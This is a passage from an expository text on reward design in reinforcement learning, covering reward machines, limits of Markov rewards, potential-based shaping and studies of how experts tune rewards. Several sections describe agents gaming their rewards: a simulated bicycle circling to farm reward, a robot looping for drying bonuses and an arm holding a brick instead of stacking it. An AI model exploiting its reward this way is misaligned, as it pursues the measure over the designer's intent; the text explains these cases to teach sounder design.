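A reward function with this kind of memory is called a reward machine. *RM-VLM* (2026) builds reward machines from task descriptions in ordinary language. It defines one as a finite set of memory states, rules for moving between them and a reward for each move. Software can also derive the memory from a logical formula. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) gives a mining example in which an agent that reaches the marketplace gets a reward of 1 if it has collected gold and 1.1 if it has collected platinum. A standard reward machine gives a fixed reward for each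 move, so it can't represent rewards that vary by chance. The paper extends it to cover them.

A reward that expresses the rule may still be hard to learn from. Stepping on the drying tile changes the bit but brings no immediate reward, so the robot has to discover by trial and error that it leads to reward later. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) gives the agent a perfect record of its progress, which makes the task Markov, and then separates tasks whose reward trains the agent to take the steps that advance the record from tasks whose reward does not.

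In *Formal Language Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Quint, Xu and colleagues (2019) attached a small rule-tracking machine to the robot's state. Some of their rules depend on history, such as a ban on moving left, right, left and right in succession. In their twelve simulated navigation and pushing tasks, however, the safety rule was to avoid touching hazards. The machine's input was the distance to the nearest hazard, sorted into ten levels, and the robot's own sensors already supplied that distance. Robots with the added state broke the rule less in nine tasks and earned more reward in seven. These results suggest that it helps to present relevant information in a convenient form, but they are little evidence that memory of the past helps.

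### Memory for several rules

Each independent rule may need its own bit of memory. If the robot must also wipe its wheels after crossing mud, it can be clean and dry, clean and wet, muddy and dry, or muddy and wet. With k such rules there are up to 2ᵏ combinations, and the right action may differ in each. On an eight-by-eight grid, the 64 positions become 128 states with one such rule, 65,536 with ten, and about 67 million with twenty.

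Some sets of rules need far fewer memory states. Five errands in a fixed order require only six, one for each number of errands completed, whereas five errands in any order require 32. A neural network also doesn't store a separate entry for every combination. Quint and colleagues, for example, compress a machine with n states into about log₂ n numbers before feeding it to the network, so 1,024 states become 10 numbers. The network must still be trained on enough of the combinations to act well in them.

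Storing the entire past is impractical because the number of possible pasts grows too quickly, although it would spare the designer from deciding what to remember. A robot with four possible moves has over a million sequences of moves after ten steps. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues warn of this exponential growth, which is why a short summary such as "wet" is valuable.

Sometimes the robot's surroundings already show what happened earlier, so no separate memory bit is needed. In *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (Shah, Wadhwania and Shah, 2020), a robot sets a dinner table, and one possible rule is that the bowl must not go down before the plate. The finished table looks the same in either order, but the state includes which objects are in place, so a reward function can penalize the robot for placing the bowl while the plate is missing.

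### What memory can and cannot repair

These examples bear on the reward hypothesis, Richard Sutton's claim that every goal or purpose can be understood as maximizing the expected sum of a single numerical reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives five conditions on a designer's preferences that are together necessary and sufficient for the hypothesis to hold with a Markov reward.

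Four are the standard axioms of expected utility theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern introduced:

- Completeness: the designer can compare any two prospects, even if only to be indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: the comparisons don't run in circles.
- Independence: mixing two prospects with the same third one, in the same proportions, doesn't change which is better.
- Continuity: if one prospect ranks between two others, some mixture of those two is exactly as good as it.

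Bowling and colleagues call the fifth condition temporal γ-indifference. If the same step comes before two possible futures, it may shrink the preference between them by a factor between 0 and 1, but it may not reverse it. (The factor acts as the discount, and it can differ from step to step.)

The drying rule violates this fifth condition if the state is only the robot's position. A designer would rather have the robot go straight to the charger than visit the drying tile first, but this preference reverses if the robot steps into water before both futures. If the state also includes the wet bit, charging wet and charging dry are different events. The two futures after the water then differ from the original two, so the condition can hold.

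If only the first four conditions hold, a suitable reward still exists. At each step, it equals the amount by which that step changes the value of the history so far. This reward may depend on the whole history, so, as Bowling and colleagues point out, computing it may require complete memory.

Violations of the first four conditions are harder to repair. Suppose the designer will accept lava on at most 20% of runs and, within that limit, wants the robot charged quickly. A detour with a 10% chance of touching lava is then better than the shortcut, which always touches it. But suppose the robot takes a slow, lava-free route on 90% of runs and either the detour or the shortcut on the other 10%. Both mixtures stay within the limit, and the one with the shortcut is faster, so it is now the better choice. This reversal violates independence. Giving the robot a memory of the current run can't fix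 this, because the limit applies to the average over many runs.

In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) studied three kinds of task that a single Markov reward usually can't express. The first is a task with several objectives. They proved that if any Markov reward reproduces the designer's ranking of all policies, so does a weighted sum of the separate rewards. This rules out most other ways of combining objectives, such as comparing policies on lava first and using charging only to break ties, or judging each policy by its worst score.

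Skalse and Abate set a demanding standard, since they require the reward to rank every pair of policies correctly. If the designer only needs a chosen policy to be optimal, some Markov reward will achieve that, provided the policy always takes the same action in the same state. Without wind, for example, a lava penalty of 9 was enough to make the safe detour the best choice. Skalse and Abate reply that training on a realistic robot rarely finds the best policy, so the ranking of imperfect ones matters. That is a good reason to care about the theorem, but it doesn't mean that a weighted sum will fail on every task with several objectives.

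Skalse and Abate's second kind of task involves risk. A designer may prefer a guaranteed return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or 0, although the gamble averages 5.5. In expected utility theory, one could represent this preference by replacing each return with a utility that rises more slowly as the return grows. They proved that, with a discount factor of at least 0.5, no Markov reward can produce such utilities for all conceivable trajectories, because if two rewards rank those trajectories identically, one return equals the other multiplied by a positive constant, plus another constant.

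Memory helps with some tasks involving risk. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that first receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses between 0 and 1, with a penalty for variance in the total. Always choosing 1 gives an average total of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of the first reward gives a total of exactly 1 every time. If the penalty is more than 2 per unit of variance, the second policy is better, but the agent can follow it only by remembering the first reward.

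*Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) quotes David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton as claiming that a single reward can represent both weighted combinations of objectives and risk-averse utilities, and argues against relying on such rewards. The claim is clearly correct for weighted combinations, and it can be correct for risk-averse utilities if the state includes a running total of past rewards.

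The third kind of task concerns what the robot could do rather than what it does, such as "always be able to return to the start". Skalse and Abate call such tasks modal. In any one known environment, a designer can list the states with no way back and penalize them. But no single reward works in every environment, unless the requirement makes no real difference. If the charging robot must always be able to reach a charger, the designer would have to redo the list whenever a tile changed. Abel and colleagues found a related limit for ordinary tasks. Some have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

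*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that researchers should be open to other ways of describing goals. Abel and Ho list eleven, from plain Markov rewards to temporal logic, and rate eight as more expressive than a Markov reward.

### What a richer state leaves to the designer

A Markov reward can express rules about the robot's own past once the state includes the relevant facts. The drying rule was a problem only because the state lacked such facts. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that their negative results depend on restricting rewards to the given state. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) defines preferences relative to a chosen record of the past, so the same plan can have a different value after a different history.

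The designer still has to know which facts to track. The wet bit works because the designer decided that water sets it and the drying tile clears it. If the drying tile needs two steps to work, or if puddles count as water and the designer didn't think of them, the reward will enforce a slightly different rule from the intended one.

The robot must also be able to sense those facts after training. Vamplew and Foale (2026) point out in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* that this differs from ordinary reinforcement learning, where a robot with a finished policy no longer needs the reward. Engineers can therefore measure rewards with thermal cameras or motion-capture equipment in the laboratory and leave that equipment behind. But if the policy relies on a record of past rewards, the robot has to keep measuring them after deployment.

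Vamplew and Foale illustrate this with a task that has two objectives, where the overall score is the lower of the scores on each. The first step gives (4, 0) or (0, 4) with equal probability, and the robot then chooses which objective receives another 4. With a record of the first step, it can always finish with (4, 4), for an overall score of 4. Without one, it chooses wrongly half the time and averages 2. Vamplew and Foale then add an alternative first move that always leads to (3, 3). A robot that will lose its reward sensor after training should take that move and score 3. If it learned its policy with the sensor, it will take the random first step instead and average 2 once the sensor is gone. Replacing the sensor with a learned prediction of the reward doesn't help this policy, because the prediction for the first step is (2, 2) whichever outcome occurred.

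The wet bit has the same weakness if it comes from a moisture sensor that exists only in the simulation. A camera that recognizes water tiles could keep the bit up to date, but it might miss a splash. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the robot is wet when the bit reads "dry", and that visiting the drying tile still adds 6 steps. If p is the penalty for charging wet, and we ignore the discount that both options share, the robot earns an average of 10 − 0.05p by going straight to the charger and 5.31 by drying off first. If p is between 4.69 and 93.7, the robot dries off when the bit reads "wet", goes straight to the charger when it reads "dry", and charges wet on 5% of the "dry" runs. If p is higher, the robot visits the drying tile every time, as it would with no memory.

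## Bonuses for partial progress

If its state records whether it is wet, the charging robot can learn to dry off before it charges, but at first it reaches the drying tile only by chance. To speed up learning, a designer can give the robot a bonus for drying off.

On harder tasks, a robot rewarded only for success may never learn. *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations* (2017) compares rewards for a simulated robot hand. When the hand earned a reward only for completing the task, training failed on every task except in-hand manipulation, where the hand repositions an object within its grasp.

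### When the bonus becomes the goal

Suppose drying off pays 2, and only a wet robot can collect it. Stepping on and off the tile then earns nothing, but the robot can get wet again. Put the drying tile where the detour starts, so that the charger is 8 steps away on one map and 14 on the other, and put some water nearby, so that a trip from the tile through the water and back takes 4 steps. If a robot that has just dried off repeats this trip forever, the bonuses are worth

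2 × 0.9⁴ + 2 × 0.9⁸ + 2 × 0.9¹² + … = 2 × 0.6561 / (1 − 0.6561) = 3.82

Going to charge is worth 4.30 on the 8-step map and 2.29 on the 14-step map. The robot charges on the first map, but on the second it walks between the water and the drying tile until somebody stops it. It never charges on the second map, so it never breaks the drying rule.

The robot goes to the charger if the charger is at most 9 steps away and loops if it is further. Equivalently, the robot goes to the charger only if the bonus is below 2.26 on the 8-step map and below 1.20 on the 14-step map. As with the lava penalty, a designer who tested only the shorter map would see nothing wrong.

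Raising the discount factor helped when wind made the detour risky, but here it makes the problem worse. It increases the value of reaching a distant charger, but it increases the value of collecting bonuses forever by more. At 0.99, the loop is worth 48.8, while charging is worth 9.23 on one map and 8.69 on the other, so the robot loops on both.

The designer could give the bonus only once per run, which takes another bit of memory. This prevents the endless loop, but the bonus can still lead the robot to make one pointless trip through the water. On the 14-step map, a robot that starts dry on the drying tile earns 2.81 by getting wet, drying off and then charging, compared with 2.29 for going straight to the charger.

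Another option is to penalize the robot for undoing its progress. Zhou and Li (2021), in *Programmatic Reward Design by Example*, discuss an agent on a grid that has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. If the penalty for dropping the key is smaller than the bonus for picking it up, the agent can collect extra reward by repeatedly picking it up and dropping it. (With a discount factor of 0.9, a penalty of nine tenths of the bonus is enough to prevent this, because the next bonus comes one step after the penalty.) But Zhou and Li warn against large penalties for redundant actions. If the penalty for closing the door is too large, a half-trained agent may learn to avoid the door.

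They also tested whether ruling out such obvious mistakes is enough. They set conditions on the rewards, for example that no event may earn a larger reward than reaching the goal, and then picked random amounts that met those conditions. They tried three sets of amounts on each of three tasks. In a larger version of the key-and-door task, agents learned faster than with a reward for the goal alone. In a task with several rooms they learned more slowly, and in the hardest maze their performance tended to fall as training went on. Three sets per task is a small sample, but it shows that sensible-looking bonuses don't always help.

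### A bicycle that rode in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal 1,000 metres away. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalize it for riding away, and the bicycle rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres (quoted in Klassen, 2016, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, seminar slides).

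On each lap of such a circle, the bicycle gets 40 to 100 metres closer to the goal and then loses the same distance. After 10 to 25 laps, the distance it has ridden towards the goal adds up to that of a direct trip, and it can keep collecting the reward. Riding in circles is also physically stable for a bicycle, so the program could keep circling without the bicycle falling over.

If the reward function had penalized riding away from the goal as much as it rewarded riding closer, each lap would have earned a total reward of roughly zero. A year later, three researchers turned this idea into a general rule.

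### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, give every state s a number Φ(s), which they call its potential. The designer chooses it as a rough guess at how good the state is. For a step from state s to state s′, the robot receives its ordinary reward plus

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

F adds the potential of the new state, s′, and subtracts the potential of the old one. The formula discounts the potential of s′ by γ because F is valued at the time the robot leaves the old state, and the robot reaches s′ one step later.

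Over a run of N steps, the shaping terms add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it. The second adds γ²Φ(s₂) and the third subtracts it, and so on. Everything cancels except the two ends:

γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

If the designer sets the potential to 0 wherever a run ends, this leaves −Φ(s₀). The result is the same if the run never ends, provided the potential is bounded, because γᴺ shrinks towards 0. The robot can't influence where it starts, so shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount. The ranking of policies, including which one is best, therefore stays the same.

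For the charging robot, let Φ be 2 when it is dry and 0 when it is wet. The trip through the water then looks like this:

| Step | Change | F | Discounted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, onto dry floor | dry to dry | 0.9 × 2 − 2 = −0.2 | −0.20 |
| 2, into the water | dry to wet | 0 − 2 = −2 | −1.80 |
| 3, out of the water | wet to wet | 0 | 0 |
| 4, onto the drying tile | wet to dry | 0.9 × 2 − 0 = 1.8 | 1.31 |
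| Total | | | −0.69 |

The total equals 2(0.9⁴ − 1), or about −0.69. A robot that stands on the drying tile for four steps receives −0.2 each time, which adds up to the same total after discounting. Any four steps that start and end dry give this total, so the robot gets no extra reward for going through the water.

Here are the returns of a robot that has just dried off, under each version of the reward:

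| Reward | Charge, 8 steps away | Charge, 14 steps away | Loop forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charging only | 4.30 | 2.29 | 0 |
| Plus 2 for each drying | 4.30 | 2.29 | 3.82 |
| Plus potential-based shaping | 2.30 | 0.29 | −2 |

Shaping lowers every entry in the first row by 2 and leaves the differences between them unchanged. A wet robot still receives 1.8 as soon as it steps on the drying tile, so it gets the early hint the designer intended.

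A potential that matches the true value of each state gives the strongest hints. If we ignore water and lava, charging is worth 10 × 0.9ᵈ to a robot d steps from the charger, so we set Φ to that. Each step towards the charger then leaves the robot's total unchanged, standing still subtracts 10% of the current potential, and a step away subtracts 19%. The robot can therefore tell good steps from bad ones before it has ever found the charger. Designers rarely know the true values, but a wrong guess doesn't change which policy is best. Ng and colleagues describe how to construct potentials from distances and from subgoals.

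Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* explains why the guess is harmless. Many learning algorithms store an estimate of the return from each action in each state and correct it with experience. Wiewiora proved that starting these estimates at the potential leads to the same updates as adding the shaping terms to the reward. The potential therefore acts as an initial estimate that experience can correct, whereas a flat bonus stays in the reward however much the robot learns.

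Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If a bonus depends only on the state, the action and the next state but doesn't have the form of F, it changes the best policy for at least one combination of environment and underlying reward. Such a bonus can still be harmless in a particular environment, as the flat bonus of 2 was on the 8-step map.

### What the guarantee depends on

The potential has to be 0 wherever a run can end. Suppose touching lava ends the run and gives a reward of −1, but the designer forgets to reset the potential to 0. A robot that is dry when it enters the lava then keeps its potential of 2, which acts as a reward for ending the run. If no charger is within reach and the lava is 2 steps away, walking into it is worth 0.81 × (2 − 1) = 0.81 more than standing still.

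The potential also has to stay fixed during a run. If being dry has a potential of 2 when the robot dries off, but the designer lowers it to 1 before the robot gets wet again, the robot gains 2 and loses only 1. Knox's *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* lists an extension that allows potentials to change over time. The terms still cancel if the robot loses the same amount on leaving a state as it gained on entering it.

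No potential can fix a wrong underlying reward. For example, suppose the wet robot is 5 steps from the charger and needs 6 extra steps to dry off first. If the penalty for charging wet is 4, below the required 4.69, charging wet returns 3.54 and drying off first returns 3.14. The robot starts wet, with a potential of 0, so shaping adds 0 to both returns. Shaping may help the robot find the drying tile sooner, but with enough training the robot will still learn to charge wet.

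The guarantee also covers only the best policy, and training may stop well short of it. If a designer mistakenly gave wet states the higher potential, the robot would head for puddles early in training and might take a long time to recover. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* (2023) compares potential-based terms with ordinary shaping on a simulated running humanoid. The potential-based terms sped up learning only slightly, but the results depended much less on how large the designer made them. This lower sensitivity may be more useful than faster learning to a designer who has to choose weights by trial and error.

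Despite this, most successful applications in robotics have used ordinary shaping. Eight of the publications that Knox and his colleagues studied closely in their review of driving rewards include shaping. None used a recognized safe method or stated which terms were shaping and which described the task. Experts often shape without checking whether they need to. Knox recommends first writing a reward that describes the task, then adding a separate shaping function if necessary. Keeping the two separate lets a designer see when the shaped return keeps rising but performance on the task does not. Software can also build the potential from a formal specification, based on how much of the task remains.

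### How a bonus can keep a run from ending

A designer who wants the charging robot to stay dry could subtract 2 for every wet step or add 2 for every dry step. The second version gives exactly 2 more per step, so the two would rank runs the same way if every run lasted equally long.

Charging ends the run, however. If the robot earns 2 for every dry step, standing still on dry floor forever is worth 2 × (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 18. Going to a charger 8 steps away is worth 14.56, which is 4.30 for charging plus 10.25 for the dry steps on the way, so the robot stays where it is. With the penalty for wet steps instead, standing still is worth 0 and going to the charger is worth 4.30, so the robot charges.

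Charging earns the robot a reward of 10 but gives up all later bonuses, which are worth 9 times the bonus per step. With any bonus above 1.11, the robot therefore avoids the charger on every map, regardless of distance. Roy and colleagues describe this as the counterpart of the problem with step penalties, because bonuses can make an agent delay the end of a run. More generally, Knox states that adding a constant to the reward leaves the best policies unchanged if all possible trajectories from each state have the same length. Tasks that end at a goal or a failure usually don't meet this condition.

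Knox also shows how a bonus for progress can fail in this way. The agent earns 1 for each step towards the goal and 0 for any other step, and reaching the goal ends the run. With no discounting, an agent that keeps stepping back and forth earns an unlimited total. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent next to the goal earns 0.9 by entering it and 4.26 by stepping away and back forever. An extra reward for arriving would have to exceed 3.74 to make the agent finish. A reward of −1 per step until the goal avoids this problem because, without discounting, the return is minus the time taken, so the agent maximizes it by arriving as soon as possible.

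The constant of −7 in the cabinet-door reward can be understood the same way. It keeps the reward negative at every step, even when the door is open and at rest, so the robot gains by finishing if success ends the run. Without the constant, the robot would earn more than 4 per step by holding the door open and moving it slightly, so it would have a reason never to let the door come to rest.

A designer who wants to use bonuses can instead make every run the same length and keep giving reward after the robot has succeeded, so the robot doesn't lose future reward by succeeding. The next example uses this approach, but the robot still has to get from one bonus to the next.

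### Rewards in stages

Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a Lego brick and stack it on another. The arm has six joints and a gripper with three fingers, and each run lasts 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds. They tried four rewards, each of which adds something to the one before:

| Reward per step | Result |
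|---|---|
| 1 while the bricks are stacked | no progress |
| also 0.25 for lifting the first brick at least 3 cm | learns to grasp, but very slowly |
| also 0.125 for having the fingers close to the brick | learns to grasp much sooner, then stops improving |
| also amounts that rise smoothly as the fingers near the brick and as the held brick nears its place | learns to stack |

In the last version, the arm receives a reward of up to 0.125 while reaching for the brick, between 0.25 and 0.5 while carrying it, and 1 once it is stacked. As in the cabinet-door reward function, a later stage always gives a higher reward than an earlier one.

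Even so, while designing these rewards, Popov and colleagues found that in one version the arm held the brick without stacking it, because the reward for grasping stopped before the reward for stacking began. Completing the full task still earned more. An arm that carries the brick to the right place and holds it there can earn at most 150 × 0.5 = 75 in a run, before discounting, while policies that reliably stack the brick earn over 100. But to get from holding the brick to stacking it, the arm has to pass through states that give less reward than the one it is in.

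How much this matters depends on the arm's skill. Suppose the arm earns a reward of 0.5 per step while it holds the brick and 1 per step once the brick is stacked. Lowering the brick takes 2 steps with no reward, and a failed attempt loses the brick for the rest of the run. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a long run, holding on is worth 0.5 / 0.1 = 5, and an attempt that succeeds with probability s is worth s × 0.9² / 0.1 = 8.1s. Trying to stack is therefore better only if s is above about 62%. An untrained arm succeeds far less often than that, so it learns to hold on and gets no practice at stacking.

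If the reward for holding continued until the reward for stacking began, trying to stack would be worthwhile once the chance of success reached 50%. Doubling the reward for stacking as well would lower that threshold to 25%. Closing the gap between the two rewards therefore helps, but a robot early in training may also need a large step up in reward to make its first clumsy attempts worthwhile. The extra 1.5 for an open door in the cabinet-door reward closes a similar gap.

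Popov and colleagues report two other failures. In one, the arm learned a grip that earned the grasping reward but was unsuitable for stacking. Keeping later rewards higher doesn't prevent this, because the grasping reward is the same whether or not the grip is useful. Training the parts of a task as separate skills, as Zhu and colleagues did in 2026 with picking and placing, doesn't remove the risk either, since a grip that works for picking can still be wrong for placing. In the other failure, the arm flipped the brick over because the program calculated the grasping reward from the wrong point on the brick. Presumably, flipping the brick raised that point without the arm having to lift the brick.

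The arm could also learn without any of these bonuses if it didn't always start from the beginning. Popov and colleagues started training runs at random points along the path of a controller that could already do the task. Some runs began with the brick almost in place, so the arm came across the reward for stacking by chance and could then learn the earlier steps. With a reward for stacking alone, all ten arms they trained learned the full task within a million steps, a tenth of the number needed with the staged reward and ordinary starts. This method requires a person or program that can already stack the bricks, but the designer doesn't have to decide how much reward to give for a good grip.

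## Tuning rewards by trial and error, by people and by language models

Designers usually choose weights and bonuses by trial and error. They write a reward, train the robot, watch what it does and revise the reward if they don't like the result. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reported that 92% of 24 experts surveyed had used trial and error for their most recent reward function. The driving researchers whose work Knox and colleagues reviewed had all used it too.

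This loop corrects the mistakes the designer sees. If the charging robot walks through lava at a penalty of 4, the designer can raise the penalty to 6 and train again. But every round uses a particular set of maps, learning algorithm and settings, and the designer keeps whichever reward works with those. Booth and colleagues call a reward overfitted if it beats an alternative in the conditions the designer tried but loses to it over a wider range of conditions.

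### A task with four numbers

Booth and colleagues measured overfitting with a task called Hungry Thirsty, adapted from a 2009 paper by Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto. An agent moves around a small grid with some walls, food in one corner and water in another. At each of 200 steps, it moves to a neighbouring tile, eats or drinks. It is hungry unless it ate at the previous step. It can eat only at the food, and only when it isn't thirsty. At every step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and it stays thirsty until it drinks at the water. The task metric is the number of steps on which the agent isn't hungry.

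Drinking plays the same part here as drying off does for the charging robot. It has no value in itself, but the agent has to do it before it can do what counts. The state already records hunger and thirst, so the agent needs no extra memory. The reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination:

[hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, neither]

The task metric corresponds to [0, 0, 1, 1]. A designer can add shaping, for example by raising the second number above the first, which rewards the agent for having drunk.

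Booth and colleagues let each number take one of nine values between −1 and 1. They removed combinations that obviously make staying at the water the best policy, which left 5,196 reward functions. For each one, they trained ten agents for 2,000 runs with Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table of estimated returns. They ranked the reward functions by how many steps the agents spent without hunger during training, then changed one setting and ranked them again.

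They compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that are in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite orders, with a correction for ties. Tau is 1 for identical rankings and near 0 for unrelated ones.

| Setting changed | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| Discount factor, 0.99 to 0.8 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor, 0.99 to 0.5 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor, 0.8 to 0.5 | 0.12 |
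| Learning rate, 0.25 to 0.05 | 0.11 |

Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.07 means that the two rankings agree on 53.5% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. Finding that one reward beats another at a discount factor of 0.99 therefore tells a designer almost nothing about which is better at 0.8. The reward [−1, −1, −1, 0.1] is an extreme case. Over 1,000 further training runs at a discount factor of 0.8, agents spent an average of between 87,000 and 102,000 of their 400,000 training steps without hunger. At 0.99, the average was between 5,000 and 20,000.

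A different discount factor can change which policy is best, as it did for the charging robot. The learning rate only sets how strongly each new experience changes the agent's estimates, so it can't change which policy is best. Yet changing it altered the ranking of the rewards almost completely. Some of this must be chance, since rankings based on ten agents per reward would differ somewhat even with identical settings.

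Booth and colleagues also compared four learning algorithms, using 107 rewards that experts had written. Tau ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. The largest gap was for the reward [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1]. Agents trained with DDQN spent an average of 232,055 steps without hunger, while those trained with A2C spent 107 steps. When the researchers repeated this comparison with 30 new agents for each algorithm, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000. The gap was still large, but it had shrunk by almost half, which is normal when the most extreme of many cases is tested again.

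These results also affect research that compares algorithms. If researchers have tuned the reward with their own algorithm, another algorithm that does worse on that reward isn't necessarily worse. Booth and colleagues suggest defining two rewards, one that states the task and one that researchers can adjust to help the algorithm learn, and measuring success only with the first.

### What thirty experts wrote

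Booth and colleagues then asked 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning, including 17 doctoral students and seven advanced undergraduates, to design a reward for Hungry Thirsty. Each had an hour to choose the four numbers, an algorithm and its settings, and could train as many agents as time allowed. Each earned $40, plus $10 if their agent finished in the top ten. The first 12 participants struggled on a six-by-six grid, so the other 18 got a four-by-four one.

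The researchers calculated the best policy for each submitted reward directly, without a learning algorithm, and checked whether that policy avoided hunger as well as the best policy for the task metric did. Of the 30 rewards, 25 passed when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 passed when they were in opposite corners. So 16 experts, or 53%, submitted a reward that described the wrong task in at least one layout.

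One of them, labeled P25 in the study, submitted [−1, 0.3, −0.35, 1]. P25 reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best, being both was worst, and thirst was worse than hunger. This is a sensible ranking of individual moments, but an agent that stands at the water and keeps drinking is hungry but not thirsty, so it earns 0.3 at every step.

Suppose the food is nine steps away, the greatest distance on the small grid, and ignore discounting. Walking to the food earns 0.3 per step, the same as drinking, until the agent becomes thirsty, so it loses nothing on the way there. At the food, it earns 1 per step, which is 0.7 more than it would get by drinking. On average it can eat for nine steps before it gets thirsty, for a gain of 6.3. It then has to walk back for nine steps, both hungry and thirsty, at −1 per step instead of 0.3, and loses 11.7. Even a trip that reaches the food before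 thirst sets in leaves the agent more than 5 points behind on average, and on 61% of trips it gets thirsty before it arrives, so the best policy under this reward is to drink forever.

Another participant, P23, submitted [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1]. With this reward, eating for nine steps gains 9 × 0.5 = 4.5 compared with drinking, and each step of the walk back loses 0.55. The trip is worthwhile if the food is three steps away, because the walk back loses only 1.65, but at nine steps it loses 4.95 and the agent earns more by staying at the water. P23 remarked during the session that a positive reward for being only hungry would lead the agent to collect it at the water, but still submitted 0.5 for that state.

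Most of the experts (83%) made comments like P25's, which judge each state by itself. Only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time or that the agent might visit some states more often than others. Booth and colleagues consider this focus on single states the main reason for the invalid rewards. A similar mistake kept the charging robot from its charger, because the bonus for staying dry was small but the robot could collect it two hundred times.

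Nearly all the experts (97%) added shaping, although every available algorithm could learn from the task metric alone. The reward [0, 0, 1, 1] would have been valid in every layout without further tuning.

The sessions also gave evidence of overfitting. Of the 22 experts who had tried several rewards and whose final one was valid in the easy layouts, 15 had rejected an earlier reward that did better with at least one of three standard algorithms. P20, for example, tried [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1] and ended with [−5, 15, 5, 100]. With DDQN, agents trained on the earlier reward spent 138,092 steps without hunger, compared with 1,031 for the final one. Divided by 100, the final reward is [−0.05, 0.15, 0.05, 1], which is fairly close to the earlier one. Multiplying all the weights by 100 doesn't change which policy is best, but it can evidently prevent an algorithm from finding that policy.

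The figure of 15 out of 22 probably overstates the problem. An earlier reward counted as better if it led to 20,000 more steps without hunger over a million steps of training, a difference of 2%. The test compared several earlier rewards under three algorithms, so an expert had many chances to fail it.

Booth and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only one task, whose true metric was known. Most participants were students who had an hour, and the positions of food and water changed at random each time they trained an agent, so some may never have seen their reward fail. A professional would have more time, but their reward would usually have more than four numbers, and the metric would be harder to write down.

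### Treating the written reward as evidence

If experts often write rewards that work only in the layouts they had in mind, a robot shouldn't take a written reward literally in a new layout. In 2017, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used this idea to develop inverse reward design, a method that treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants and infers a range of possible true rewards from it.

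The algorithm considers many candidates for the true reward. For each one, it calculates how well a robot following the written reward would score under that candidate in the designer's test environment. A higher score makes the candidate more likely, because a competent designer with that goal could well have chosen the written reward.

Suppose the charging robot's designer has tested only the map with the 8-step detour and settled on a lava penalty of 4. On that map, the detour is the best route for any true penalty above 2.79. True penalties of 4 and 40 therefore fit the written reward equally well, while a true penalty of 1 fits badly, because the shortcut would then be better.

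Now the robot moves to the map with the 14-step detour. If it takes the 4 literally, it walks through the lava. If it regards 4 and 40 as equally likely, it takes the detour, because the shortcut's average return is −11.26 and the detour's is 2.29 either way. The robot then does what the designer would want, even though the designer never tested this map.

Someone still has to decide how cautious the robot should be. If wind gives the detour a 10% chance of ending in lava, the detour returns 1.96 when the true penalty is 4 and −0.95 when it is 40. A robot that goes by the average return sets out, while one that prepares for the worst case stays put, as the robot did when the penalty was very large.

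Booth and colleagues see their results as support for inverse reward design, since many of their experts wrote rewards that were valid in some layouts and not in others. But the method assumes that the written reward leads to good behaviour where the designer tested it, and five of the 30 experts wrote rewards that failed even with food and water in neighbouring corners. Applying the method to these five rewards would lead to the wrong conclusions.

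Ellis Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Anca Dragan extended the idea in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018). The designer writes a separate reward for each environment instead of looking for one that works in all of them. The algorithm treats these rewards as observations and infers a common reward that would explain them.

For the charging robot, a designer might choose these penalties one map at a time:

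| 14-step map with | Penalty the designer chooses | Penalties that produce the same behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| no wind | 6 | above 5.28 |
| a 10% chance of lava on the detour | 20 | 5.86 to 28.2 |
| a 30% chance of lava on the detour | 8 | 7.54 to 9.41 |

Each of the three choices, 6, 8 and 20, works on its own map, but only 8 works on all three. Their average, 11.3, doesn't work either, because the robot wouldn't set out in the strongest wind. The range that works on all three maps is 7.54 to 9.41. An algorithm can derive this range from three easier decisions, so the designer doesn't have to find it by trial and error.

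The method works only if a common reward exists. On a map with a 40% chance of lava, no penalty works, so the designer can't give the algorithm a valid example to combine. Dividing the problem makes good weights easier to find, but it doesn't expand what a weighted sum can express.

### Comparing a reward with preferred runs

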